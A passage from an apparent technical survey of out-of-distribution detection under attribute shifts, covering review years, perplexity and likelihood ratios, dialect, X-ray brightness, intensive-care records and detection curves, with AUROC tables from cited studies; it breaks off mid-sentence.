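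A length-matched control would largely settle whether the Mahalanobis score detects review length. For each 2014 review, the researcher would pick a 2005 review with the same length and label, then recompute the AUROC on the matched groups. A drop to about 50% would mean the score had been detecting length, while a result near 77% would mean it had been detecting wording or subject matter. Also matching the share of sentiment words would isolate the effect of the remaining differences. Cutting every review to its first 50 words would be simpler but less reliable, since a long review may open with the plot and give its verdict only at the end.

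Shorter reviews are part of how people wrote in 2014, so a detector that responds to length is picking up a real change in style. But it would also flag a short review from 2005 and accept a long one from 2014. Balancing positive and negative reviews does not remove all other differences between the years. If "positive" covers both four and five stars, for example, a growing share of five-star reviews would make the task easier without any change in style. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the year test that controls for such differences.

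### Detecting unfamiliar text by its likelihood

Park and colleagues left out density estimation methods, which estimate how probable the input itself is, because they do not use the classifier. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, had compared density estimation with MSP, which they call a calibration method. They divide a text's features into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A background shift changes mainly $\phi_b$, as when reviews of books replace reviews of films.

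If the two sets of features are independent, the background drops out of the classifier's probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The last step works because $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label. A pure background shift therefore doesn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence, for the same reason that the sideways feature didn't affect it in the two-dimensional example. But the probability of the whole text, $p(x)$, depends on both sets of features.

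To estimate $p(x)$, Arora and colleagues used a language model, which predicts each word (or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The detector uses perplexity, the average surprise per word:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. High perplexity marks a text as unfamiliar.

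They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, an early language model, on the in-distribution texts without labels. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of about the same size, as the classifier for MSP. Of their 14 dataset pairs, 12 are background shifts and two are semantic shifts. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. Each example in SNLI, MNLI and RTE is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first.

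| Training text | New text | Perplexity AUROC (%) | MSP AUROC (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| News, five topics | News, other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | new classes |
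| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | new classes |

Perplexity did better than MSP on 11 of the 12 background shifts, while MSP did better on both semantic shifts. But these datasets differ in many ways at once. A simple classifier trained on word counts from both datasets separated every background pair with an AUROC of at least 96.7%, so the difference is easy to detect when examples of both are available.

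The same study includes a purer test of style. Arora and colleagues trained on one of five MNLI genres at a time (fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides) and tested on the other four. Across these 20 pairs, perplexity scored between 60.6% and 92.7%, with telephone conversations the easiest to recognise. MSP scored between 45.3% and 59.2%. It fell below 50% in seven pairs, and in six of those the classifier was more accurate on the new genre than on the one it was trained on. Among the background shifts between datasets, MSP fell below 50% only from RTE to SNLI, where accuracy was also higher. This makes it more likely that the later Amazon reviews are simply easier, although most accuracy differences between genres are small.

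In Arora and colleagues' terms, the Amazon test isn't a pure background shift, because the share of sentiment words belongs to the semantic features $\phi_s$. That is why MSP changes. But the classes are the same and the evidence for them is probably stronger, so MSP rises instead of falling. The test therefore doesn't clearly count as either a background shift or a case of new classes.

### When unfamiliar text is easy to predict

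Perplexity can also rate shifted text as more typical than in-distribution text. Arora and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs that other researchers had altered automatically to expose weaknesses in classifiers. Its AUROC was 19.6% on pairs with "and true is true" appended five times, because language models predict repeated text easily. It was 4.5% on pairs that differ by a swapped antonym, since the second sentence mostly repeats the first. Perplexity also failed to detect a single misspelled word (43.9%). MSP scored between 51.6% and 57.7% on these three sets.

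This makes it hard to guess how well perplexity would work on the Amazon reviews. If many reviews from 2014 were short and formulaic, such as "Great book, loved it", a model trained on 2005 reviews might give them lower perplexity than reviews from 2005, which would make them look more typical. But being short also raises a text's perplexity, because the first few words of any text have little context and are the hardest to predict.

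Length matters far more if the detector uses the total probability instead of the average per word. If each word has a probability of 1/20, a 20-word sentence has a log-probability of about −60 and a 200-word review has one of about −600, so the sentence looks much more likely. Arora and colleagues tested this with long IMDB reviews as in-distribution data and short SST-2 sentences as new text. The AUROC was near zero for total probability and 96.9% for perplexity, which is based on the average per word.

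Larger models do not cure this. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on posts from 20 internet newsgroups. Scored by total probability, SST-2 sentences had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the much longer IMDB reviews reached 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues then compared the model before fine-tuning, $p_\theta$, with the model after it, $p_{\theta'}$:

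$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

A high ratio means that learning the newsgroup posts did not help the model to predict the text. Length and repetition affect the top and bottom of the fraction alike, so much of their effect cancels. The ratio scored 100% on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain probability to an implicit assumption that unfamiliar text could be any string of characters, most of which are gibberish. The gap between short and long texts suggests that length was also a large part of the problem.

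Film reviews differ from newsgroup posts in subject and task, so a perfect score here doesn't show that the ratio can detect a change of style. A stricter test would be to fine-tune a language model on the 2005 Amazon reviews and calculate the ratio for each later year.

Some evidence also supports perplexity as a general measure of how unfamiliar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used it to measure how far reworded statements lie from a model's training data, and checked the measure on OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. The main analysis led to the same conclusions when repeated with counts of short word sequences.

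### What fine-tuning removes

The comparison with MSP doesn't include distance, which was the better score on the Amazon reviews. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested all three approaches in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. In four of their dataset pairs, the new texts have the same classes as the training texts but come from a different source. These pairs match SST-2 with IMDB for sentiment and tweets with Wikipedia comments for toxic language, and each dataset serves in turn as the training data. In four other pairs, the new texts belong to new classes. They calculated distances both in RoBERTa's original features and in those of the fine-tuned classifier.

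| Score | Same classes, new source (AUROC, %) | New classes (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Mahalanobis, original features | 93.3 | 74.2 |

With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar texts, the Mahalanobis score caught 70% of the texts from a new source when computed on the original features and 19% when computed on the fine-tuned features. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes but made the detection of a new source much worse.

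To find out why, Chen and colleagues saved the network at several stages of fine-tuning on SST-2 and tested how well a simple classifier could use its features to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The classifier became less accurate on both as fine-tuning went on, and the AUROC for IMDB reviews also fell. Methods that preserve more of the original features reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

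The original features may do well at separating IMDB from SST-2 largely because they record sentence length, the property chosen as a probe. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), while SST-2 sentences average 19. A detector with an AUROC above 90% on such data might do much worse at separating two authors or two decades if the texts were equally long. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) describes language models without fine-tuning as near perfect at detecting text from another domain, but a change of domain generally involves a change of subject too.

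Park and colleagues' sentiment Transformer probably discarded some of the same information, because it was trained only to predict sentiment labels. Distances in the features of a general language model might therefore detect the later reviews better than 76.8%. Showing that any gain came from style would again require a length-matched control.

### Publisher and register

For the many language models that write text instead of choosing a class, the equivalent of an attribute shift is a familiar task applied to a new kind of writing. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to summarise BBC news and gave it CNN and Daily Mail articles, articles from other publishers (Newsroom), Reddit posts, and chat conversations (SAMSum).

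| New text | Perplexity of the model's summary (AUROC, %) | Mahalanobis on averaged input features | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 41.7 | 69.0 | 97.5 |
| Newsroom | 52.9 | 86.4 | 98.5 |
| Reddit | 82.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| SAMSum | 77.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

News from another publisher is the smallest change of style in the table, and both ordinary scores detect it least well. Perplexity on the model's own summary scores below 50%. An earlier study that Hofmann and colleagues cite suggests a likely reason. When a model trained on BBC articles summarises CNN articles, a common failure is to write "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is very easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Perplexity still flagged 22% of the articles at a 5% false-alarm rate, so some summaries must have had very high perplexity while many others had unusually low perplexity.

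The Mahalanobis score has a different problem, because the standard method loses information by averaging the features of all the tokens in a text before measuring the distance. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. If familiar texts have tokens near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and unfamiliar ones have tokens near $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both average to $(0,0)$, and no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD instead learns several weighted averages, each emphasising different tokens. This raised the hit rate on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 8% to 87%.

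A detector that focuses on individual tokens could also identify CNN articles from a single marker, because they often begin with the network's name in brackets. Removing publishers' names and standard phrases from all the articles before scoring them would show how much of the 97.5% reflects the journalists' writing style.

### Dialect and author

Dialect allows the tightest control because one can write the same message in two dialects. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared texts in African American English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. In nine language models from three families, a simple classifier identified the question's dialect from the model's internal state with at least 99% accuracy. When Yang fed the text to the models letter by letter, to rule out differences in tokenization, accuracy was still between 86% and 99.6%.

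The information about dialect is therefore present, and subject matter can't explain it. But the classifier had labelled examples of both dialects, which a detector would lack. In a separate model that represents a text's meaning as a vector, the two versions of a tweet had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts (1 means the same direction). Distances between these vectors would mostly reflect what a tweet is about, and might miss the dialect.

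Likelihood would be more sensitive. In 93% of the pairs, the models' next-word predictions were on average less certain for the African American English version. A detector based on perplexity would therefore tend to flag speakers of that dialect more often. The 93% is not an AUROC, though, because it compares two versions of the same text, while a detector has to compare texts on different subjects, some of which are harder to predict in any dialect. Yang also found that all the model families tested were less accurate on the African American English versions of reasoning problems.

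Research on changes of author usually addresses a different problem from out-of-distribution detection. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) asked four large language models to find where the writing style in a document changes from one sentence to the next. Without any training for the task, the models beat the baselines of the competition that supplied the documents. However, they compared neighbouring sentences, whereas a detector has to compare a text with a whole training set.

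### The effect of time in other kinds of writing

Other collections change more gradually than the Amazon reviews. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The changes between neighbouring years were small, and the change from 2022 to 2023 was the smallest. Yet the change from 2016 to 2026 was the largest over any ten-year span, and a classifier separated recent papers from older ones with a score of 0.864. A detector that compared each year only with the previous one would have found little. Park and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing every year with 2005.

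*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) represented web documents as vectors and measured how their average position moved from year to year. Within one collection, the movement over time was as large as the distance between some pairs of collections. A test on a batch of texts could detect such a movement, but a detector that scores each text separately might not.

Time also doesn't always make a classifier more confident in the right answer. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated AI-text detectors that had learned what human writing looks like from 2010 texts. By 2020, human writing had changed enough that the detectors increasingly mislabelled it as AI-written. Unlike the Amazon reviews, these texts moved towards the decision boundary and some crossed it, so MSP would catch only those that ended up close to it. In contrast, *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), a German test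 of whether two texts have the same author, found no sign that accuracy had dropped on texts written since generative AI became common.

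## Patient and imaging attributes in medical data

In the face and review tests, other properties changed along with age or year, so it is hard to tell which change a detector responded to. X-ray brightness is easier to isolate because a researcher can alter it without changing anything else about the patient. Detectors did fairly well on large changes of this kind. They usually did much worse on real differences between patients, mostly in hospital records.

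### Hand X-rays at different brightness levels

Park and colleagues used the RSNA Bone Age dataset, which contains left-hand X-rays labeled with each patient's sex and age (0 to 20 years). They kept the patients aged 10 to 12 and trained a ResNet18 to tell boys' hands from girls'. It classified 93.0% of unaltered test images correctly. The in-distribution data were 3,000 unaltered X-rays. For the shifted data, they multiplied the brightness by 15 factors between 0, which turns the image black, and 4.5, with 200 boys and 200 girls at each factor.

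Despite the dataset's name, the shifted attribute is brightness, not age. The shift is also synthetic, and multiplying pixel values only imperfectly imitates real machine settings. An underexposed X-ray is usually grainier as well as darker, and many machines correct the brightness automatically before anyone sees the image.

The table gives AUROC and the hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, both in per cent and averaged over five training runs:

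| Factor | MSP, AUROC | ODIN, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | MSP, hit rate | ODIN, hit rate | Mahalanobis, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 93.7 | 12.1 | 59.3 | 50.2 |
| 0.4 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| 0.6 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 64.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 1.2 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
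| 1.6 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 10.2 | 29.3 | 20.8 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 11.5 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 3.0 | 75.1 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 13.3 | 92.1 | 72.3 |
| 4.0 | 83.4 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 16.8 | 99.3 | 85.6 |

All three scores improve as the brightness factor moves away from 1.0 in either direction, so Park and colleagues count this as the easy case, where confidence and distance both work. That is generous to MSP, which flags only 11.5% of the images at twice the normal brightness and 16.8% at four times. Even ODIN misses almost half of the X-rays at twice the normal brightness. Energy stays within two points of MSP throughout, as it did on faces.

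Brightening is easier to detect than darkening by the same ratio. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 91.9% when brightness is multiplied by 2.5, and 79.5% when it is divided by 2.5 (a factor of 0.4). This is probably because pixel values have a maximum. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, multiplying by 2.5 turns every pixel above 102 pure white, so detail in the brighter parts of the bone is lost. Darkening squeezes the values together but mostly keeps their order.

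In the row for black images, MSP has an AUROC of 93.9% but a hit rate of 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points over the five runs. Those hit-rate figures are only possible if two runs flagged every black image and three flagged none. All 400 black images are identical, so the network gives them the same confidence, and the threshold flags either all of them or none. If the network is less confident on the black image than on 90% of ordinary X-rays, for example, the AUROC is 90%, but the detector still accepts the image because the cut-off lies at the least confident 5%.

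A sex classifier must also be wrong on exactly half of these images, since it gives the same answer for 200 boys and 200 girls. The loss of accuracy at the other factors is unknown, because Park and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered X-rays. A network might well classify a hand correctly at a factor of 1.6, and failing to flag the image would then do little harm.

### A second run with patients of all ages

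Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, repeated the brightness test while testing their own clustering-based detector. Three of the four authors had also worked on the original, so this isn't an independent replication, but the set-up differs in useful ways. They used patients of all ages, trained on 9,811 X-rays instead of 3,000, and averaged over ten runs. They also applied every factor to the same 1,400 test images, so the shifted and unshifted groups show the same hands, which is a stricter control than the face test or the review test had.

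| Score | Factor 0.4, Park and colleagues (AUROC, %) | Factor 0.4, Dua and colleagues | Factor 2.0, Park and colleagues | Factor 2.0, Dua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.7 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| ODIN | 64.5 | 56.4 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.5 | 70.5 | 85.8 | 81.6 |

MSP barely changes, but the Mahalanobis score drops by nine points at a brightness factor of 0.4. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The wider age range may explain the drop, because hands from infancy to adulthood vary far more in shape and bone structure than hands at 10 to 12. If the training features also vary more, the same brightness change covers fewer standard deviations. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different learning rates and numbers of training passes.

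In the second study, ODIN's AUROC is within a tenth of a point of MSP's at almost every factor. With two classes, the temperature can't change how inputs are ranked, so Dua and colleagues must have perturbed the pixels little or not at all. The comparison suggests that perturbation produced most of ODIN's advantage in the first study.

Dua and colleagues also show that training can make a detector insensitive to brightness. They took SSD, a detector that learns its features without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture, and trained it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When the alterations included brightness factors from 0.6 to 1.4, SSD could not detect changes within that range. When the factors ranged from 0 to 2, it missed even extremely dark and light pictures. Developers of medical classifiers often vary brightness in training so that the diagnosis won't depend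 on the imaging machine. A detector that uses such a classifier's features may then fail to detect that the machine needs adjusting.

### When the network predicts an age

Many medical models output a number instead of a class, so they have no top-class probability to use as an out-of-distribution score. The usual substitute is to measure how much several predictions for the same input disagree. Dua and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 trained to predict a patient's age from a hand X-ray. Its average error on unaltered images was 0.8 years.

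Dua and colleagues compared three standard ways to get several predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble trains separate networks, ten in this case, from different random starting points. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to a network's weights from late in training and samples new networks from it, and they combined it with an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes the image, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions.

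| Factor | Deep ensemble (AUROC, %) | SWAG with ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
| 0.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| 1.6 | 58.6 | 63.5 | 44.5 |
| 2.0 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 38.4 |
| 3.0 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 25.8 |
| 4.5 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 77.8 | 76.7 | 31.0 |

The averages make the two ensembles look better than they are, because nine of the 20 brightness levels are factors of 2.5 to 6.5, at which an X-ray is largely white. For the eight altered levels from 0.2 to 1.8, the deep ensemble averages only 54.7% and SWAG 55.3%. A person can easily see that a hand X-ray at a fifth of its normal brightness looks wrong, but the age predictions of ten separately trained networks vary hardly more than usual.

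Monte Carlo dropout's AUROC of 14.9% means that it assigns higher certainty to a random overexposed X-ray than to a random normal one about 85% of the time, which is a worse problem than low sensitivity. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays a day and sets the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, or 50 a day. If a fault in the machine then makes every image three times too bright, the number of alarms falls to zero, because the method flagged none of the images at that factor. A detector with an AUROC of 50% would still raise 50 alarms a day. Staff who saw the alarm rate fall would think that the images had improved.

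The arithmetic of dropout suggests how this can happen. If the method switches off each feature $h_i$ in the last layer with probability $q$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the predicted age is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}) = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. The formula contains nothing about the training data. It measures how strong the features are, and an image that produces weak features gets a small variance however strange it is. In the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, unfamiliar images did produce weaker signals from layer to layer. A black or white-out X-ray may do the same, although Dua and colleagues didn't measure this. They also report one result per method without a margin of error, so another network might give a less extreme reversal.

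### Children's chest X-rays after training on adults

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a test based on patient age. The in-distribution data are chest X-rays from the NIH collection, which the paper treats as adult, and the network learns to classify them as healthy or abnormal. The out-of-distribution inputs are children's chest X-rays, which can also be healthy or abnormal, so the classes stay the same.

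The children's images come from a separate dataset of pneumonia cases, so they differ from the adult images in hospital, equipment and file preparation as well as in age. Web photographs caused the same problem in UTKFace. Training on adults from several hospitals and testing on children from those same hospitals could reduce this problem.

The RSNA hand X-rays would also allow a cleaner test than the one Park and colleagues ran on them. The collection covers ages 0 to 20, so a researcher could train on 10- to 12-year-olds and use unaltered X-rays of four-year-olds as the shifted data. This test would also be a good comparison with the face experiment, because sex differences in both the hand and the face grow with puberty.

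### Intensive-care patients by age, sex and admission

Health records allow more direct tests, since one database contains many kinds of patient. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used MIMIC-III, which covers intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers many hospitals across the United States. Their networks used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, they calculated six statistics over each of seven stretches of time, giving 588 features per patient. They removed one group of patients from the training data and tested whether a detector would flag that group as unfamiliar.

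The methods tested included MSP and several measures of disagreement on single networks, ensembles and networks with random weights or dropout. Two other detectors ignored the prediction task. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each input, where a large reconstruction error marks the input as unusual. The other, probabilistic PCA, fits a simple bell-shaped distribution to the inputs. Newborns were the only group that these methods reliably detected.

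The last column below shows how well the models ranked the patients in each group by risk of death, where 0.5 is chance. The same models scored between 0.84 and 0.85 on MIMIC-III as a whole. (The table leaves out one type of model that predicted poorly everywhere.)

| Group removed from training | Features whose average differs (%) | Detected | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 69.9 | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
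| Planned admissions | 64.5 | No | 0.86–0.88 |
| Emergency admissions | 59.4 | No | 0.71–0.75 |
| Black patients | 50.5 | No | 0.83–0.85 |

Detection is badly needed for newborns because the models do worse than chance on them, tending to give higher risks to babies who survive than to babies who die. Applying adult norms could easily have this effect. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but worrying in an adult, while a rate of 80 is reassuring in an adult but dangerous in a newborn. But newborns may also be unusually easy to detect. The study's stated criteria include only patients aged 18 or over, and planned and emergency admissions already add up to 100% of the data, so the newborns seem to have come from outside the main sample. Their records may differ in what staff measured and how often, as well as in physiology.

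Emergency admissions worried Ulmer and colleagues most. The detectors were barely better than guessing, and the predictions were clearly worse, so a doctor would get poor advice without any warning. It is less clear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliarity, because emergency patients make up 87% of the data, and removing them leaves roughly 2,000 stays for training instead of 14,800. Outcomes for emergency patients may also be harder for any model to predict. A network trained on 2,000 mixed stays would show how much each of these factors matters.

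By contrast, the models predicted outcomes for planned admissions slightly better than average. Ulmer and colleagues list this group among those where the networks' uncertainty scores failed worst. If these patients are easier cases, a network would be more confident about them than about the emergency patients it was trained on, much as the sentiment classifier was more confident about later book reviews.

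The undetected shifts in sex and ethnicity seem to have had little effect on performance. One of the ensembles scored 0.84 on the full data, 0.82 on women, 0.83 on men, 0.80 on White patients and 0.84 on Black patients.

### Why many different features still give no detection

It may seem surprising that detectors fail when half or more of the features differ. Ulmer and colleagues counted a feature as different if a statistical test on the group averages gave $p < 0.01$. With thousands of patients, tiny differences pass. In MIMIC-III the training set contains about 6,700 women and 8,100 men, so the smallest difference that counts, in standard deviations, is

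$$d = 2.58\sqrt{\frac{1}{6700}+\frac{1}{8100}} \approx 0.043$$

For two bell curves that far apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, or 51.2%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A batch test would easily detect such a difference, but we can learn almost nothing about a single patient from it. Combining many weak features could help if they were independent, but these are not, because the first 10% of a heart-rate record is also part of the first 25% and the first 50%.

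Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, with 24 detectors, three network designs and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. The table gives AUROC for three of the detectors. MSP and Mahalanobis use a residual network, and the autoencoder works directly on the records.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Data | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Autoencoder (%) |
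|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | Younger adults | eICU | 47.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| Over 70 | Younger adults | MIMIC-IV | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Women | Men | eICU | 53.7 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Women | Men | MIMIC-IV | 46.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| White | Other ethnicities | eICU | 51.3 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| Same-day surgery | Other admissions | MIMIC-IV | 55.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Heart and vascular unit | Other care units | MIMIC-IV | 65.0 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

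None of the 24 detectors exceeded 57.0% for age or 55.1% for sex. The low age scores are partly due to how the researchers split the data. A 71-year-old counts as familiar and a 69-year-old as unfamiliar, although patients so close in age are hard to tell apart. Patients in different care units differ much more, because one recovering from heart surgery gets different treatment and monitoring from one with pneumonia.

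The age result is surprising because age is one of the recorded variables, so a rule that checked it would separate the two groups perfectly. The study doesn't mention removing the age column for this test, but a distance-based score could easily miss the shift even with the column present, for the same reason that one shifted feature was hard to detect among 128. If the patients over 70 have a mean age of 79 with a standard deviation of 6, and there are 588 other independent features, the score would separate 61-year-olds from them with an AUROC of only about 57%. This estimate is rough because real features are far from independent.

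X-ray files often record the patient's age and sex and the scanner model. When an attribute is recorded, a hospital can compare it with the range in the training data. A learned detector is more useful for attributes that are missing or recorded incorrectly.

### Patients from another hospital

Both record studies also treated one whole database as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. This is a real change of site, although it is more than a change of one attribute, since patients, treatment and record-keeping all differ. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found these shifts far easier to detect than shifts in age or sex, but only with some scores:

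| Trained on | New patients from | Network | MSP (AUROC, %) | Mahalanobis (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | Plain feed-forward | 51.2 | 84.3 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | Residual | 63.6 | 96.9 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | Transformer | 74.3 | 84.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | Plain feed-forward | 13.4 | 98.9 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | Residual | 19.5 | 99.7 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | Transformer | 66.1 | 94.2 |

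At 13.4%, MSP is as misleading as Monte Carlo dropout was on overexposed hands. The plain network trained in Boston is more confident about patients from elsewhere than about its own. The cause is probably different, though. Networks of this type use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so far from the training data their output follows a straight line. If an input moves from $x$ in direction $v$, the gap between the class scores eventually becomes

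$$g(x+tv) = at+b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Unless $a$ is zero, the gap grows without limit as $t$ increases, and the winning probability approaches 1. Pixel values can't go past black or white, but a number in a health record can be almost anything. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature in eICU by 1,000, as an entry in the wrong unit might do, the plain network's MSP had an AUROC of 14.2%, while its Mahalanobis score reached 89.2%.

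The transformer did not show this reversal, perhaps because its attention layers aren't linear far from the data. The other eICU networks did not show it either when the new patients came from Boston, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute to the variety of hospitals in the training data. But the scaling test shows that this variety did not protect the plain network from a single extreme value.

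Ulmer and colleagues found that a standard neural network ranked patients by risk of death no worse at a new site. Its AUROC was 0.87 when it was trained on either database and tested on the other, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.85 it reached when tested on the same database. Flagging every patient from the new hospital would therefore have warned doctors about predictions that ranked patients as well as usual. But AUROC measures only the ranking. The predicted risks at the new hospital could all have been double the true risks without changing the AUROC, and a doctor who treats everyone above a 20% predicted risk would then treat many patients unnecessarily.

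Health records contain no images, so these results provide little evidence about how detection works when the scanner changes. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides open benchmarks for detection in medical imaging, and a scanner test would fit well among them. The scanner's effect is hard to separate from the patients' because hospitals with different scanners usually also treat different people. Scanning the same patients on both machines would solve this, but with X-rays it would mean a second dose of radiation. Tissue slides are more convenient, since a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines and compare the images' scores.

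## How detection changes with the size of the shift

Most benchmarks give a detector one score for each unfamiliar dataset. Park and colleagues instead changed a single attribute in steps, so their results form a curve of AUROC against the size of the shift. Such a curve shows how far an attribute has to change before a detector responds, and whether a larger shift is always easier to detect.

### Reading a detection curve

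The point where a curve becomes distinguishable from chance depends partly on test set size, because the random error in AUROC shrinks as the set grows. The standard deviation of that error is 2.9 percentage points with 200 familiar and 200 shifted inputs, and 0.29 with 20,000 of each. A large enough test set might show that a detector responds very slightly to 21-year-olds, but this would not make the detector more useful.

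A more practical measure is how large the shift must be before a detector catches half the shifted inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. On X-rays, ODIN reaches this detection rate at twice the normal brightness, and the Mahalanobis score reaches it at 2.5 times. None of the scores Park and colleagues tested reaches it for any age or year.

A detector's AUROC can fall below 50% under a small shift before rising as the shift grows. When Park and colleagues summed the Gram-matrix score over all layers, its AUROC was 37.9% for X-rays at 0.8 times the normal brightness, 61.9% at 0.6 and 99.0% at 0.4. The score therefore tended to rate slightly darkened X-rays as more typical than unaltered ones, which a test at 0.4 alone would not have revealed. This is probably because mild darkening weakens the network's signals and so brings some unusually high values back into the range seen in training, while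 only stronger darkening pushes many values below that range.

By contrast, detection with the classifier from *Generalized ODIN* stays within two percentage points of chance for factors from 0.2 to 4.5, but reaches 97.8% for a completely black image.

Brightness is the only one of the three attributes that Park and colleagues shifted in both directions. The Mahalanobis score detects brightness factors of 0.4 and 1.6 about equally well, so detection is roughly symmetric when the shift is measured as a difference from the normal factor of 1. When the shift is measured as a ratio, brightening is easier to detect than darkening, because a 1.6-fold brightening is detected about as well as a 2.5-fold darkening.

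The curve also varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis score's AUROC is 0.2 points on 2014 reviews and 4.4 points on one-year-olds. The hit rate can vary far more than the AUROC. At three times the normal brightness, the Mahalanobis AUROC is 95.4% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while the hit rate is 72.3% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. A hospital would normally train only one network, so it could easily end up with a detector that misses half of the overexposed X-rays.

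### Grading images by content and style

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* evaluates detection on a grid of content shift and style shift instead of along a single curve. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, grades more than 11 million images from ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 21,000 classes, by how far their content and their style are from those of ImageNet-1K images.

The grading relies on CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable feature vectors. Texts are easy to edit, so the researchers wrote descriptions that differed only in subject or only in style. They then trained a matrix $W$ to rotate the features so that a change of subject mainly affects the first half of the vector and a change of style mainly affects the second. For a feature vector $f$ of length $l$,

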